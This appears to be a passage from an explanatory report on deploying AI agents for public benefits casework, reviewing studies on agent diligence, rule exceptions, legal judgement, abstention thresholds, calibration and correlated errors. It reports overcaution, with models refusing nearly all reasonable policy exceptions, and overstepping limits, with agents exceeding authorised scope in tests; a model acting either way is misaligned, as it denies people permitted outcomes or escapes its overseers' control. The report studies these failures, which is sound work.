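In all these tests, somebody tells the agent what to achieve. Office instructions are often vaguer, such as "have a look at the proposals". In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) studied what agents do with instructions like this. They built four folders of records, for a city's participatory budget, a hospital's ward planning, a college's course catalogue and a programme that monitors waterways. Each folder contained work that plainly needed doing, such as a pending review or a gap in the data, and an agent could work out from the files how to deal with it correctly.

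Ten models each ran 15 times in each folder under each of four instructions, for a total of 2,400 runs of up to 50 turns. Three instructions were open-ended, such as "Do what you want." The fourth was to write a short text file summarising the files in the folder.

| Instruction | Runs that read the records | Runs that produced something |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 96.9% | 18.7% |
| Explicit task | 50.0% | 86.0% |

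With open instructions, the agents read nearly everything but mostly did not act on what they read. They spent more than a quarter of all turns across the experiment rereading files. With an explicit task, most agents produced the requested file, but in half of the runs they never opened the records it was supposed to summarise.

"Produced something" includes empty and meaningless files, and only 9.3 percent of the open runs ended with a file that had checkable content and no errors. However, the agents could not ask questions. In 32.4 percent of the open runs they wrote that they needed an instruction, which might have been the right response in a real office. The explicit task was also a poor test of diligence, because a model can write a short summary of a folder from just the file names and the readme.

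Most of the ten models were also small or old. Four had 12 billion parameters or fewer, and most of the others date from 2025, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The strongest was probably Claude Sonnet 4, which is well behind the models at the top of the OSWorld 2.0 table. The results are therefore poor evidence of what the best agents of late 2026 would do, though they may be fair evidence about the cheap models an office might buy.

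A further 600 runs used the instruction "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4 in these runs because the researchers' provider no longer offered the older model. It worked on at least one of the pending items in 87 percent of its 60 runs, while the other nine models did so in 3 percent of theirs. But in 35 percent of its runs it left a file that contradicted the records, for example with a wrong budget figure. None of the other models did this in these runs, but six of them wrote almost nothing, so they had little opportunity to.

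Sonnet 4.5 is itself a 2025 model, and 60 runs is a small sample, but its results suggest that the problem staff face changes as models improve. Staff have to notice when a passive agent has done nothing, whereas with an active agent they have to find the third of its reports that contain an error, and those reports may look as good as the rest.

Kozachek and Srivastava's university used the test to choose a model for advising applicants on admissions. It picked Mistral-Small-2603, one of the least productive of the ten, because none of the files the model wrote in the test contradicted the records. That choice makes sense for an adviser, which can refer applicants to the admissions office, but it would be strange for processing claims, where unfinished work also harms people. Testing one model on one folder costs about $3, so any office could run the same test on a copy of its own records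 and decide whether it can better tolerate incorrect files or unfinished work.

### What a public office would need from a benchmark

Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, used the literature on public administration to work out what a benchmark should offer an office considering an agent. Its tasks should form a process in which later steps depend on earlier ones. They should be realistic and either come from the public sector or be subject to the same requirements, and the mix should reflect how often each kind of work occurs. The benchmark should also report what the agent costs to run and whether it works equally well for different groups of people.

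The researchers then checked more than 1,300 papers on agent benchmarks and found none that met all these criteria. Only eight benchmarks both tested a process and were relevant to the public sector, and they covered subjects such as court decisions, climate finance and logistics. About 21 percent of the papers reported costs and 2 percent reported anything on fairness. Only one paper reported both, and 77.6 percent reported neither.

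A language model did most of the labelling. The researchers compared its labels with their own on a sample of 54 papers, and agreement on whether a benchmark tested a process was weak, at 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They argue that this doesn't threaten the main finding, because the model's labels were generally more lenient than theirs. The model was more lenient on process and realism, but it was stricter on relevance to the public sector, accepting 15 percent of the papers where the researchers accepted 24 percent, so it may have missed some relevant benchmarks. The main finding probably still holds, because so few papers report on fairness at all. The papers the review discusses also seem to predate OSWorld 2.0.

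By these criteria, OSWorld 2.0 does well on process and reports costs, but most of its tasks don't come from government. The tasks in τ-bench come from shops and airlines. The folders in *Read and Ignore* resemble those in public offices, but no agent had to take one person's claim from arrival to closure. An office therefore can't use any of these scores to predict what share of its own claims an agent would complete. That share might be higher than 44 percent, since many claims are simpler than an OSWorld 2.0 task, or lower, since the office's software is older and its claimants are less helpful than a simulated user.

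The value of a score depends heavily on cost. In June, Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task and completed 20.6 percent of them, so each completed task cost about $350, not counting the time needed to check which ones were complete. A person at $40 an hour would take 1.6 hours and cost $64. By Simular's own figures, Sai costs $15.70 per task and completes 28.25 percent, or about $56 per completed task. If those figures hold up, Sai already costs less per completed task than a person, and the main expense is checking its work and finishing the other 72 percent.

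An agent could treat some claimants unfairly without this showing in its average results. The care worker mentioned staffing only in passing, whereas a lawyer would have put it in the first line, with dates. An agent that loses track of scattered details would serve people who write as she did less well. An office could check for this by testing the agent on old claims and comparing the results for claimants with and without representation.

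## Deciding cases the rules did not foresee

In each test of rule application, the rule supplied gave a definite answer, even if finding it meant working through several written exceptions. Offices also receive cases that their rules settle badly or not at all. These cases pose three different difficulties, and a system may handle one but fail at another.

The care worker's claim involves a standard, which is a rule that names a quality and leaves the caseworker to judge whether the facts have it. Many American states pay benefits to people who quit for "good cause". Colorado's version distinguishes unsatisfactory working conditions from standard ones. No table specifies whether having two staff for 40 residents is unsatisfactory, so the caseworker has to weigh earlier rulings, what other homes do, and what a reasonable person would tolerate.

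Sometimes a rule is clear, but applying it literally defeats its purpose. Suppose an office requires claimants to report in person every second Tuesday to show that they are looking for work, and a man misses his appointment because he is at a job interview. Under the wording of the rule, he loses his benefit for doing what the rule is meant to encourage.

Other situations are of a new kind. Suppose a courier works through a delivery app, and the app stops sending him orders. Nobody dismissed him, he hasn't resigned, and his account is still open. The usual categories of quit, discharge and layoff are for jobs that somebody ended. The caseworker has to find out how the app distributes orders before she can consider which category fits.

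The missed appointment is the most dangerous of these cases for a system that reads rules well, because nothing in the rule indicates a problem, whereas the other two cases look difficult.

### Vague words

A federal appeals judge has asked a language model whether "landscaping", a vague word in an insurance policy, covered installing an in-ground trampoline. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the judge called the answer helpful, though the point did not decide the case.

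Such answers may be unreliable. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, found that language models' readings of legal text are unstable and do not match human judgments well. If a model agrees that two staff for 40 residents is "unsatisfactory", then agrees that it is "standard" when the office reverses the question, the office has learned nothing about the care worker's claim. It would not know this if it had asked only once. Newer models may be more consistent than those of 2025. An office can check by asking the same question in five or six ways and counting how often the answer changes.

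Models also disagree with each other. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, takes up an old dispute among lawyers, over whether a contract is a promise that binds or an option to perform or pay. He concludes that choosing a language model is now itself an exercise of legal judgment. (He works for Filevine, a company that sells legal software.)

Caseworkers also disagree about standards, but each decides only a small share of the claims. An office that uses one model applies that model's leaning to every claimant. Claimants are then treated more equally, but a bad leaning does more harm. It is also easier to find, because a reviewer has only one model to study.

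### Ten policies and 60 ways to break them

*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2026) studies cases where following a rule to the letter gives a poor result. It uses ten short scenarios, each with a policy and a request that breaks it, and varies the size of the breach over six levels. In one, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake has set a $10 limit, and the price of the flour varies from $10.01 to $25.

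That makes 60 versions. The researchers recruited 303 American adults, who each answered one randomly chosen level of every scenario, so about 50 people saw each version. Thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta answered all 60, between five and 1,000 times per version. Every answer had to be yes or no, and the researchers compared refusal rates:

refusal rate = refusals ÷ (refusals + approvals)

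People's answers depended on the size of the breach and on who was to blame for it:

| Request | People who granted it |
|---|---|
| Buy the flour at one cent over the limit | 92.3% |
| Drive through a red light to help someone who has fainted | 83.3% |
| Pay benefits at once to a family one dollar over the income limit | 79.1% |
| Accept the return of a shirt that arrived torn, under a policy that requires its original condition | 72.7% |
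| Deliver 0.01 miles outside the delivery radius | 59.6% |
| Deliver 15 miles outside the delivery radius | 9.4% |

The models refused almost everything. OpenAI's o1 turned down the torn shirt, saying it was not in its original condition. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 versions, than Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48. The models made exceptions most often in the red-light and customer-service scenarios, where exceptions seem most clearly right, but still much less often than people did. Their refusal rates also did not track the size of the breach very well. In the customer-service scenario, Anthropic's models refused less often and then more often as the breaches grew.

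The public's majority answer is not right in every case. The returns policy exists to stop customers from wearing a shirt and sending it back, so accepting a shirt that arrived torn does not defeat its purpose. An income limit exists to draw a line somewhere, so a family one dollar over it does not show a flaw in the rule. If that family is paid, a family two dollars over will want the same treatment, and a caseworker who pays either one is acting unlawfully unless the law gives her discretion. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues concede that professionals may keep closer to policy than laypeople. A sharp generalist would presumably take back the shirt and refuse the family, but would look for a hardship provision before telling them.

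So near-total refusal is sometimes correct in a benefits office, but the models also refused the shirt, which counts against them.

The yes-or-no format probably exaggerates the problem. A shopper who finds the flour priced at $10.01 can call the friend, and a caseworker can ask a supervisor. In one version, GPT-4o advised leaving the flour and telling the friend about the price, which is overcautious but would do little harm outside an experiment.

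### Training a model to make exceptions

The researchers tried two kinds of prompt before they tried training. Naming an ethical theory barely helped, because the models used the theory to defend the refusal. When told to judge by consequences, GPT-4o still refused to spend the extra cent, saying the friend might be upset. Asking for step-by-step moral reasoning helped slightly more, reducing the average gap between GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate and people's from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points. Neither prompt told the model that it had authority to depart from the policy, which is what a supervisor would tell a new caseworker.

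Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on people's answers to a scenario, once with only the yes or no and once with their explanations, such as that a torn shirt isn't the customer's fault. The table gives the average gap between the models' refusal rates and people's, in percentage points.

| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
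| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes or no only, same scenario | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Explanations, same scenario | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Explanations, different scenario | 23.6 | 15.8 |

For GPT-4o, 50 explanations did more than 303 bare answers. The paper's abstract calls explanations critical, but for Gemini the bare answers worked slightly better, so that conclusion holds for one model out of two. (GPT-4o's figures also cover fewer scenarios than Gemini's.)

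The last row is the most interesting for an office, because a model trained on explanations about groceries also became more flexible about deliveries and returns. If this carries over to real casework, an office could train a model on a few dozen well-explained exceptions and get some benefit in situations none of them covered. The researchers checked whether the models had simply learned to say yes more often, and rejected that explanation because the fine-tuned models still distinguished between small breaches and large ones.

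The study's measure has a serious drawback, though. Roughly 60% of people approved the delivery just outside the radius. A model that always approved it would be about 40 points away from them, while a model that randomly approved six out of ten identical requests would match them almost perfectly. In a benefits office, the second model would give different answers to families in the same position. A better target is to consistently give the answer an experienced supervisor would defend, and the study doesn't measure how close fine-tuning brings a model to that.

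The study covers no models later than mid-2025, so it doesn't show whether newer ones are still so rigid. Its newest models include Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's October 2025 complaint that models are "mortally terrified of exceptions", but he seems to have meant error signals in computer code, so the remark is not evidence about policies. The differences between developers suggest that training, not anything fixed about language models, determines how rigid they are. Sixty short questions cost very little to run, so an office can test a model itself before buying it instead of relying on results from 2025.

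### GPT-5 and 61 federal judges

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago later repeated experiments on judges, using language models in place of the judges.

In the original version of the earlier experiment, *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) had 31 federal judges decide a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, varying the precedent and the defendant's personal characteristics. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more. It had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. When Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same appeal to GPT-4o in *Judge AI*, the precedent strongly affected its decisions, but the sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not.

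Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, uses a car accident case, which is much closer to office work. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, had given the case to 61 federal judges, with realistic materials and 50 minutes to decide. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both parties lived in the other state. The judge had to choose which state's law applied, and the choice could determine whether a cap limited the injured person's damages.

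Half of the versions tested a rule, because Wyoming judges must apply the law of the place where the accident happened. The other half tested a standard, because South Dakota judges must apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which in this case points to the parties' shared home state. The researchers also varied which party was more sympathetic. With two forums, two arrangements of the states and two choices of sympathetic party, there were eight versions.

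GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result every time, under both the rule and the standard. The judges reached it 52 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from choosing at random between the two states. In the journal version, Klerman and Spamann (2024) give the judges' figures as about 77 percent under Wyoming's rule and less than 50 percent under South Dakota's standard.

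GPT-5's perfect score is good evidence that it can apply a slightly awkward legal test without getting distracted, but hardly any evidence of how it would apply standards on which informed people disagree. All eight versions are the same dispute, so a model that understands one will probably get the rest right, however many times it runs. Applying the standard is also much easier than deciding whether a night shift was bad enough to justify quitting, because lawyers mostly agree on the answer once both parties live in the same state. Federal judges normally have clerks who research such technical points.

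### Mistakes or justice

*Silicon Formalism* counts every departure from the law as an error, but acknowledges that a judge who departs from the surface reading of a standard may be using discretion that the standard allows. So the judges may have been wrong almost half of the time, or many of them may have been doing justice in the particular case. A Washington Post piece on the earlier experiment, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggests that the judges' fallibility and their wisdom may be the same thing.

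The experiments help somewhat in deciding between these readings. Klerman and Spamann (2021) reported in a draft that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap, which favours the justice reading. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) posted on a law blog, the two researchers also describe some bias towards plaintiffs under both the rule and the standard. Judges would decide this way if they thought an injured person should recover all her losses, whatever the cap.

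But justice in a particular case should depend on the people involved, and the researchers found no evidence that the judges favoured the more sympathetic party. The South Dakota judges also tended to apply the law of the place of the accident, the older rule that their state's standard replaced, and this looks more like habit than mercy. The evidence on the accident case therefore favours error, along with some general generosity towards injured people.

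In the war crimes case, by contrast, the judges clearly did respond to the person. A defendant's appealing qualities might justify a lighter sentence, but they have little to do with whether a lower court got the law right. In a benefits office, the same tendency would help or hurt the care worker depending on whether her letter was touching or rude.

Posner himself is uneasy about the models' perfect record. In a lecture in April 2026, he pointed out that law students also apply the law rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. He thinks the models are rigid because they learn from the "official story", the formal reasoning in published opinions, and not from what actually moves judges.

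This rigidity is a stronger objection to an AI appeals court than to an AI caseworker. A caseworker should ignore a claimant's charm in most claims, and a legislature that sets an income limit generally wants officials to apply it. Rigidity does harm when a rule's wording defeats its purpose, as with the claimant who missed his appointment because he had a job interview. Neither experiment contains such a case, so they don't show whether GPT-5 would stop his benefit.

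### Working out an unfamiliar environment

The courier's claim requires a different skill, learning how an unfamiliar thing works. The closest benchmark is *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests of general reasoning. It puts an agent into abstract, turn-based environments, like small video games without a manual. The agent isn't told what its actions do or what counts as winning. It has to try things, form a theory of how the environment works, infer the goal, and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the environments. The score depends partly on how many actions an agent needs compared with people, so a score of 60 percent doesn't mean the agent solved 60 percent of the environments.

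When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50 percent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models. On the same day, it scored 99.9 percent on a second harness that included OpenAI's features for managing the model's context.

Scores rose from 0.50 to 62.7 in six months, which is evidence against the view, argued in the spring, that models could only handle what they had seen in training. The difference between 62.7 and 99.9 comes from the software around one model, Astra. This suggests that much of Astra's shortfall on the standard harness came from lacking a good way to retain what it had found out, rather than from weak reasoning. An agent that returns to a claim after ten days also needs to retain its earlier findings, so an office might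 gain as much from improving its harness as from waiting for the next model.

How much of this would carry over to the courier's claim? Working out how the app distributes orders resembles an ARC environment in some ways, since there is a mechanism to discover and evidence to infer it from. The differences are large, though:

- In an ARC environment, the agent can press a button and see what happens. An office can't refuse the courier's claim to find out whether refusal was right, and if it does refuse, it may hear nothing for months, or ever, because many people don't appeal.
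- The environment doesn't lie or forget. The app's operator may say that orders depend on demand when they actually depend on customer ratings, and the courier may leave out that he turned down forty orders in a row.
- The goal in an ARC environment is hidden, but it exists. Once the caseworker knows exactly how the app works, she still has to decide whether an account that receives no orders is a lost job. There may be no answer to discover, only a choice between defensible ones.

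That choice also affects people outside the case. If the office treats the courier as laid off, it should treat the next thousand couriers the same way, and the app's operator may have to pay more in contributions. A caseworker would normally take such a question to a lawyer. A high score on *ARC-AGI-3* is decent evidence that a model could prepare that question well, but almost no evidence about whether it would notice that the decision wasn't its own to make.

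### Whether machine reasoning differs in kind

Some legal scholars think that no score on any of these tests could qualify a model to judge, because judging involves more than producing correct decisions and well-written opinions. In their view, a judge must find the facts by dealing with people, which takes social understanding, and interpret the law in light of its purpose. She must also give the reasons on which she actually decided, because in a democracy those reasons entitle her to exercise the state's power over the parties.

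The argument relies on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in accordance with it. A parrot that squawks whenever the light turns red does not know the traffic code, even if it is never wrong. On this view, a model that generates text which fits the law isn't applying the law either, so developers can't make it good enough by making it more accurate.

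*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about using language models to interpret legal texts, which it calls "an attractive facade with nothing behind it". It argues that anyone can put words on a page, and that supporters of the practice have not convincingly explained what else is needed to make those words a legitimate interpretation.

Posner's lecture contains a more limited version. He said that models produce plausible legal arguments, but that it isn't clear whether those arguments are the reasons for their decisions. If a model refuses the care worker and writes that she acquiesced in the staffing, that may be why it refused her, or it may be a justification for a refusal it would have produced anyway.

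People often fail the same test. In the war crimes experiment, the judges' decisions differed greatly between the two defendants, but their written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendants' characteristics. If a decision is illegitimate whenever its stated reasons are not its real ones, many human decisions are illegitimate too. A caseworker who recognises a type and refuses it out of habit is at best acting in accordance with a rule.

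This reply shows that human reasoning doesn't always work the way the argument says it does. It doesn't refute the whole argument, because people's failures don't give models any understanding they lacked. In practice, a judge or caseworker who gives a reason can also be questioned about it, will feel some pressure to decide the next case consistently with it, and can lose her job for giving a false one. A model could face some of these checks, since an office can rerun the claim without the supposed reason and see whether the decision changes. The office can't run that experiment on a caseworker, but nobody can hold a model responsible for the result.

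The disagreement is about what the office owes a claimant. If it owes her a correct decision with reasons that hold up on appeal, whether the machine understands her case doesn't matter, and tests of accuracy and consistency can settle most of the question. But if she is owed the attention of someone who understands what it is to work a night shift with one colleague and 40 residents, no test can settle it, and even a very good model would fall short. This second position is much more persuasive for the care worker's claim than for an undisputed layoff, where an official mostly just clicks "approve". Fact-finding lies somewhere between. Whether a model can learn from people what a case requires is an empirical question, and the weaknesses of current systems there don't show that machines can't do it.

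### What the file leaves out

A related argument is that case files, from which a system would learn discretion, may leave out why officials acted as they did. In child protection, for example, a social worker might visit a family, sense that the children are choosing their words carefully, and come back unannounced on a Friday evening. The file may record two visits and no concerns, but it probably won't record what made her come back. A model trained on thousands of such files would learn how social workers write up their visits without learning how they decide to make them.

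Benefits files have the same gap, because they don't record the questions that a caseworker chose not to ask.

The reply about human inconsistency is stronger here than it was against the philosophical argument. A record may leave out skill, but it may equally leave out prejudice, tiredness or a dislike of the claimant's tone, as the war crimes judges' silence about their two defendants suggests. A model that learned only the official story would miss both the social worker's intuition and her colleague's bias. That might be a good trade-off for benefit claims, but a bad one for child protection if the intuition is what finds the children in danger. Nobody can tell from the files alone how often it does.

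*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) proposes a way to look for the difference. Researchers at Duke University and Sungkyunkwan University train a separate machine learning model for each judge on court data, such as criminal history, age and type of charge, to find which factors matter most to that judge. They also compare the outcomes of similar cases. If a model can predict a judge's decisions from a few fixed facts, the judge is in effect following a rule, which others can examine and improve. When the model fails to predict them, the judge may be responding to something individual that the data do not contain.

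The unexplained decisions include both random ones and ones based on careful listening, because the two are equally hard to predict. To separate them, someone has to read the cases and ask the judge what made the difference. An office could do the same with its caseworkers and write down the good answers, which would give it the kind of explained exceptions on which DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues trained their models. In some remaining cases, both outcomes would be defensible and nobody could say why one is better. For those, Posner says, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

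## Errors, confidence and passing cases to people

An office can leave a person the cases that could go either way, or that a system would probably get wrong, only if something identifies them first. A system that can flag the cases it is likely to get wrong can take over most of a caseload long before it can handle all of it. Otherwise, the office must either accept all of the system's errors or check all of its work.

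### Coverage and selective risk

The idea is older than language models. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Chow (1970), who worked out when a classifier should decline to answer, given what an error costs and what declining costs. In the modern version, which *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) sets out, a function *f* decides each case *x*, and a selector *g* returns 1 to let the decision stand or 0 to pass the case on. If every wrong decision counts equally:

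coverage = P(*g*(*x*) = 1)

selective risk = P(*f*(*x*) is wrong, given that *g*(*x*) = 1)

The general definition of selective risk averages a loss, so an office could count a wrong refusal as three times as bad as a wrong award.

This example again uses 1,000 invented unemployment claims, with 700 undisputed layoffs and 300 disputed quits. The system is now right on 99 percent of the layoffs and 75 percent of the quits.

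| What the system passes to people | Cases it decides | Expected wrong decisions | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 7 + 75 = 82 | 100% | 8.2% |
| Every quit | 700 | 7 | 70% | 1.0% |
| Half of the quits, at random | 850 | 7 + 37.5 = 44.5 | 85% | 5.2% |
| Nine quits in ten, and one layoff in five | 590 | 5.6 + 7.5 = 13.1 | 59% | 2.2% |

Recognising half of the hard cases is not enough to reach a selective risk of 2 percent while still deciding every layoff. The system could decide only about 30 quits itself, so it would have to recognise nine in ten. An overcautious system could also recognise that many, but it would pass on many easy claims too, as in the last row.

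Selective risk depends heavily on which half of the quits the system recognises. If the 150 it passed on included all 75 that it would have got wrong, coverage would still be 85 percent, but selective risk would fall from 5.2 to 0.8 percent. Ideally, then, a system could tell its wrong decisions from its right ones, which is a different skill from telling quits from layoffs.

Coverage also overstates the labour saved. If a layoff takes a caseworker 10 minutes and a quit takes an hour, the 700 layoffs take 7,000 of the 25,000 minutes needed for all 1,000 claims. A system that decides all the layoffs therefore covers 70 percent of the cases but saves only 28 percent of the work.

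### Setting the threshold

Most selectors give each case a confidence score and pass every case below a threshold to a person. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a simple way to choose the threshold. The office runs the system on past cases with known answers. For each possible threshold, it works out the error rate among the cases the system would have decided and adds a margin for chance. It then picks the threshold that lets the system decide the most cases while keeping that total below the target error rate.

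If an office checks 100 of the system's decisions and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3 percent. To be reasonably sure that the rate is under 1 percent, the office would need to check about 300 decisions and find no errors. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) proposes a method that works with as few as 19 checked cases, but its guarantee holds only to within 1/(*n* + 1) of the target, where *n* is the number of checked cases. With 19 cases, the guarantee could therefore be off by up to five percentage points.

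An office should also ask which error rate a supplier's guarantee covers. Some methods limit the chance of a wrong machine decision across all cases, including those passed to people. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that this differs from the error rate among the answers a system gives. A system that decides 100 of 1,000 cases and gets 40 wrong has an error rate of 4 percent by the first measure and 40 percent by the second.

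No threshold stays valid when the cases change. Suppose the system that passes a random half of the quits to people moves to an office where quits make up 500 of every 1,000 claims instead of 300. Its selective risk rises from 5.2 to 9.0 percent with no change to the system. A new rule could also raise the risk by making some easy claims hard.

### Whether confidence tracks correctness

A model is well calibrated if it is right 80 percent of the time when it reports 80 percent confidence, and likewise at other levels. Calibration alone isn't enough to decide which cases to pass to a person. The system in the example is right on 91.8 percent of all claims, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 91.8 percent confidence on every one, but those scores couldn't show which claims a person should check. That requires discrimination, which means higher confidence when the system is right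 than when it is wrong. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, which is 50 percent if the scores are random.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measured calibration and discrimination in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The Princeton researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence after it finished each of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that must browse the web and work with files. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

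A recent agent may be fairly good at flagging its mistakes on routine claims, which resemble the structured airline tasks. It may be less reliable on disputed claims, where flagging matters most, because they are more open-ended, like the GAIA tasks. These are analogies, since neither benchmark contains a benefit claim.

The Princeton researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24. Leaving those out made the agents look much better calibrated, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. An office will have the same problem if it calibrates a system against its own past decisions, some of which were wrong.

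Much of the other evidence comes from small models. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had models check their own answers and used the result as a confidence score. In one test, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen-7B answered only the 80 percent of school science questions with the highest confidence scores. Its error rate was 27.1 percent when the score came from self-checking and 36.9 percent when it came from the average probability of the words in the answer. On questions about common misconceptions, the gap was smaller, with error rates of 39.5 and 44.4 percent, and another probability score did better than both, at 37.5 percent. A confidence score that works on one kind of claim may therefore fail on another, and an office can find out only by testing the score on its own files.

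According to work reviewed in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, the confidence models state in words is often too high. *I-CALM* (2026) cites recent evidence that a model can also state its confidence and then fail to use it when choosing whether to answer. It is therefore safer for the office's own software to compare the score with the threshold than to tell the model to refer a claim when its confidence is low.

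The same software should control whether a decision can be issued. Agents have exceeded their authorised scope in tests, which was one reason OpenAI shelved the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

### Running the same case again

The Princeton researchers ran every task five times and, where the model allowed it, turned off the deliberate randomness in its output. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds on a task, its consistency on that task is:

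(2*p* − 1)²

An agent scores 1 for consistency if it always succeeds or always fails at a task, but 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five. Average consistency across all tasks was low for every model, including the newest. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

Many agents coped well when a tool failed or the data arrived in a different format, but did worse when the researchers rephrased the request without changing its meaning. This is worrying for a benefits office, because claimants describe similar problems in different words. The newest models handled rephrasing modestly better.

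An office can make use of inconsistency by running a claim several times and passing it to a person if the answers differ. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* bases its confidence score on agreement between runs, and reports that its guarantees held in all 15 combinations of model and task it tested. But agreement is a much weaker reason to accept a decision than disagreement is to pass the claim on, because a model can repeat the same mistake, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on the spacecraft cases.

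### Errors that copies share

An office might hope to fix this by having ten copies of a model vote. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, tested how much ten copies add. If *N* judges make errors whose correlation between any two of them is *ρ*, they are worth roughly this many independent judges:

*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

Errors of copies of one model had a correlation of about 0.7, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent judges, and by the same formula a thousand would be worth about the same. When ten copies traded in a simulated prediction market, the market was right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than the 70.2 percent that one copy achieved alone. Errors of models from different developers had a correlation of about 0.4, so a mixed group of ten was worth about 2.2 independent judges.

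Part of the cause seems to be preference training, in which developers train a model towards the answers that people or other models rate higher. In one 70-billion-parameter model, it raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75, but it also raised accuracy from 67.9 to 78.1 percent, so an office would hardly want to do without it.

The study tested only open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions came from a test of common misconceptions, which probably inflates the correlations because models learn the same misconceptions from the internet.

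*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even higher error correlations between stronger models, from 0.74 to 0.82 for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. But the study defined an error as the difference between the forecast and what happened. If two forecasters sensibly give an event a 90 percent chance and it doesn't happen, they have identical errors, although neither has reasoned badly. Some of the correlation therefore comes from surprising outcomes, which would produce similar errors in any two competent forecasters. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues more generally that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent judges, and on which models and questions one picks.

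Caseworkers' mistakes are correlated too, because they share a manual, a trainer and a backlog, but less so than a single model's. Suppose a new rule affects 10,000 claims, and any reader has a 5 percent chance of misreading it. If 100 caseworkers read it independently and handle 100 claims each, about five will misread it and get about 500 claims wrong. If one model handles all the claims, it has a 5 percent chance of getting all 10,000 wrong and a 95 percent chance of getting none wrong. The expected number of errors is 500 in both cases.

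A misreading of a rule is easier to notice when only some caseworkers make it. If five caseworkers refuse claims that their colleagues would award, the decisions visibly conflict, and a claimant who asks for a second look will probably get someone who read the rule correctly. When a model makes the same mistake, it refuses everyone, so no conflicting decisions expose the error. If the office also uses that model for the second look, the claimant will probably lose again.

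According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier independent judgements would. A benefits office has little control over which model other offices choose, but it can make sure that reviews and appeals in its own cases don't depend on the model that made the first decision.

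### What reviewers catch

The usual safeguard is to have a person approve each decision. If reviewers catch a share *c* of the system's errors and never overturn a correct decision, then:

remaining error rate = selective risk × (1 − *c*)

If the selective risk is 5.2 percent and reviewers catch half of the errors, 2.6 percent of the decisions still go out wrong. Offices rarely know *c*, and it may be low. The experienced loan reviewers rarely raised concerns that pointed to the forgeries in their files, although they were checking documents and not an AI system's decisions. Colorado's caseworkers usually edited the tool's drafts, which is more encouraging, but they worked under unusually good conditions.

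Even diligent reviewers can come to trust a system too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. At a selective risk of 1 percent, a reviewer who checks 50 decisions a day finds an error about once every two days, and all her other checks confirm that the system was right. Agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing means writing reasons and falling behind. If the system also supplies a fluent explanation, the reviewer may check that instead of the file. In the care worker's case, the reviewer would read that the worker quit because she disliked nights, find this consistent with the claim form, and never reach the half sentence about staffing.

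The error rate after human review can rise even as the system improves, because reviewers see fewer errors and have less reason to look for them. If selective risk falls from 5 to 2 percent while the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 70 to 20 percent, the error rate after review rises from 1.5 to 1.6 percent.

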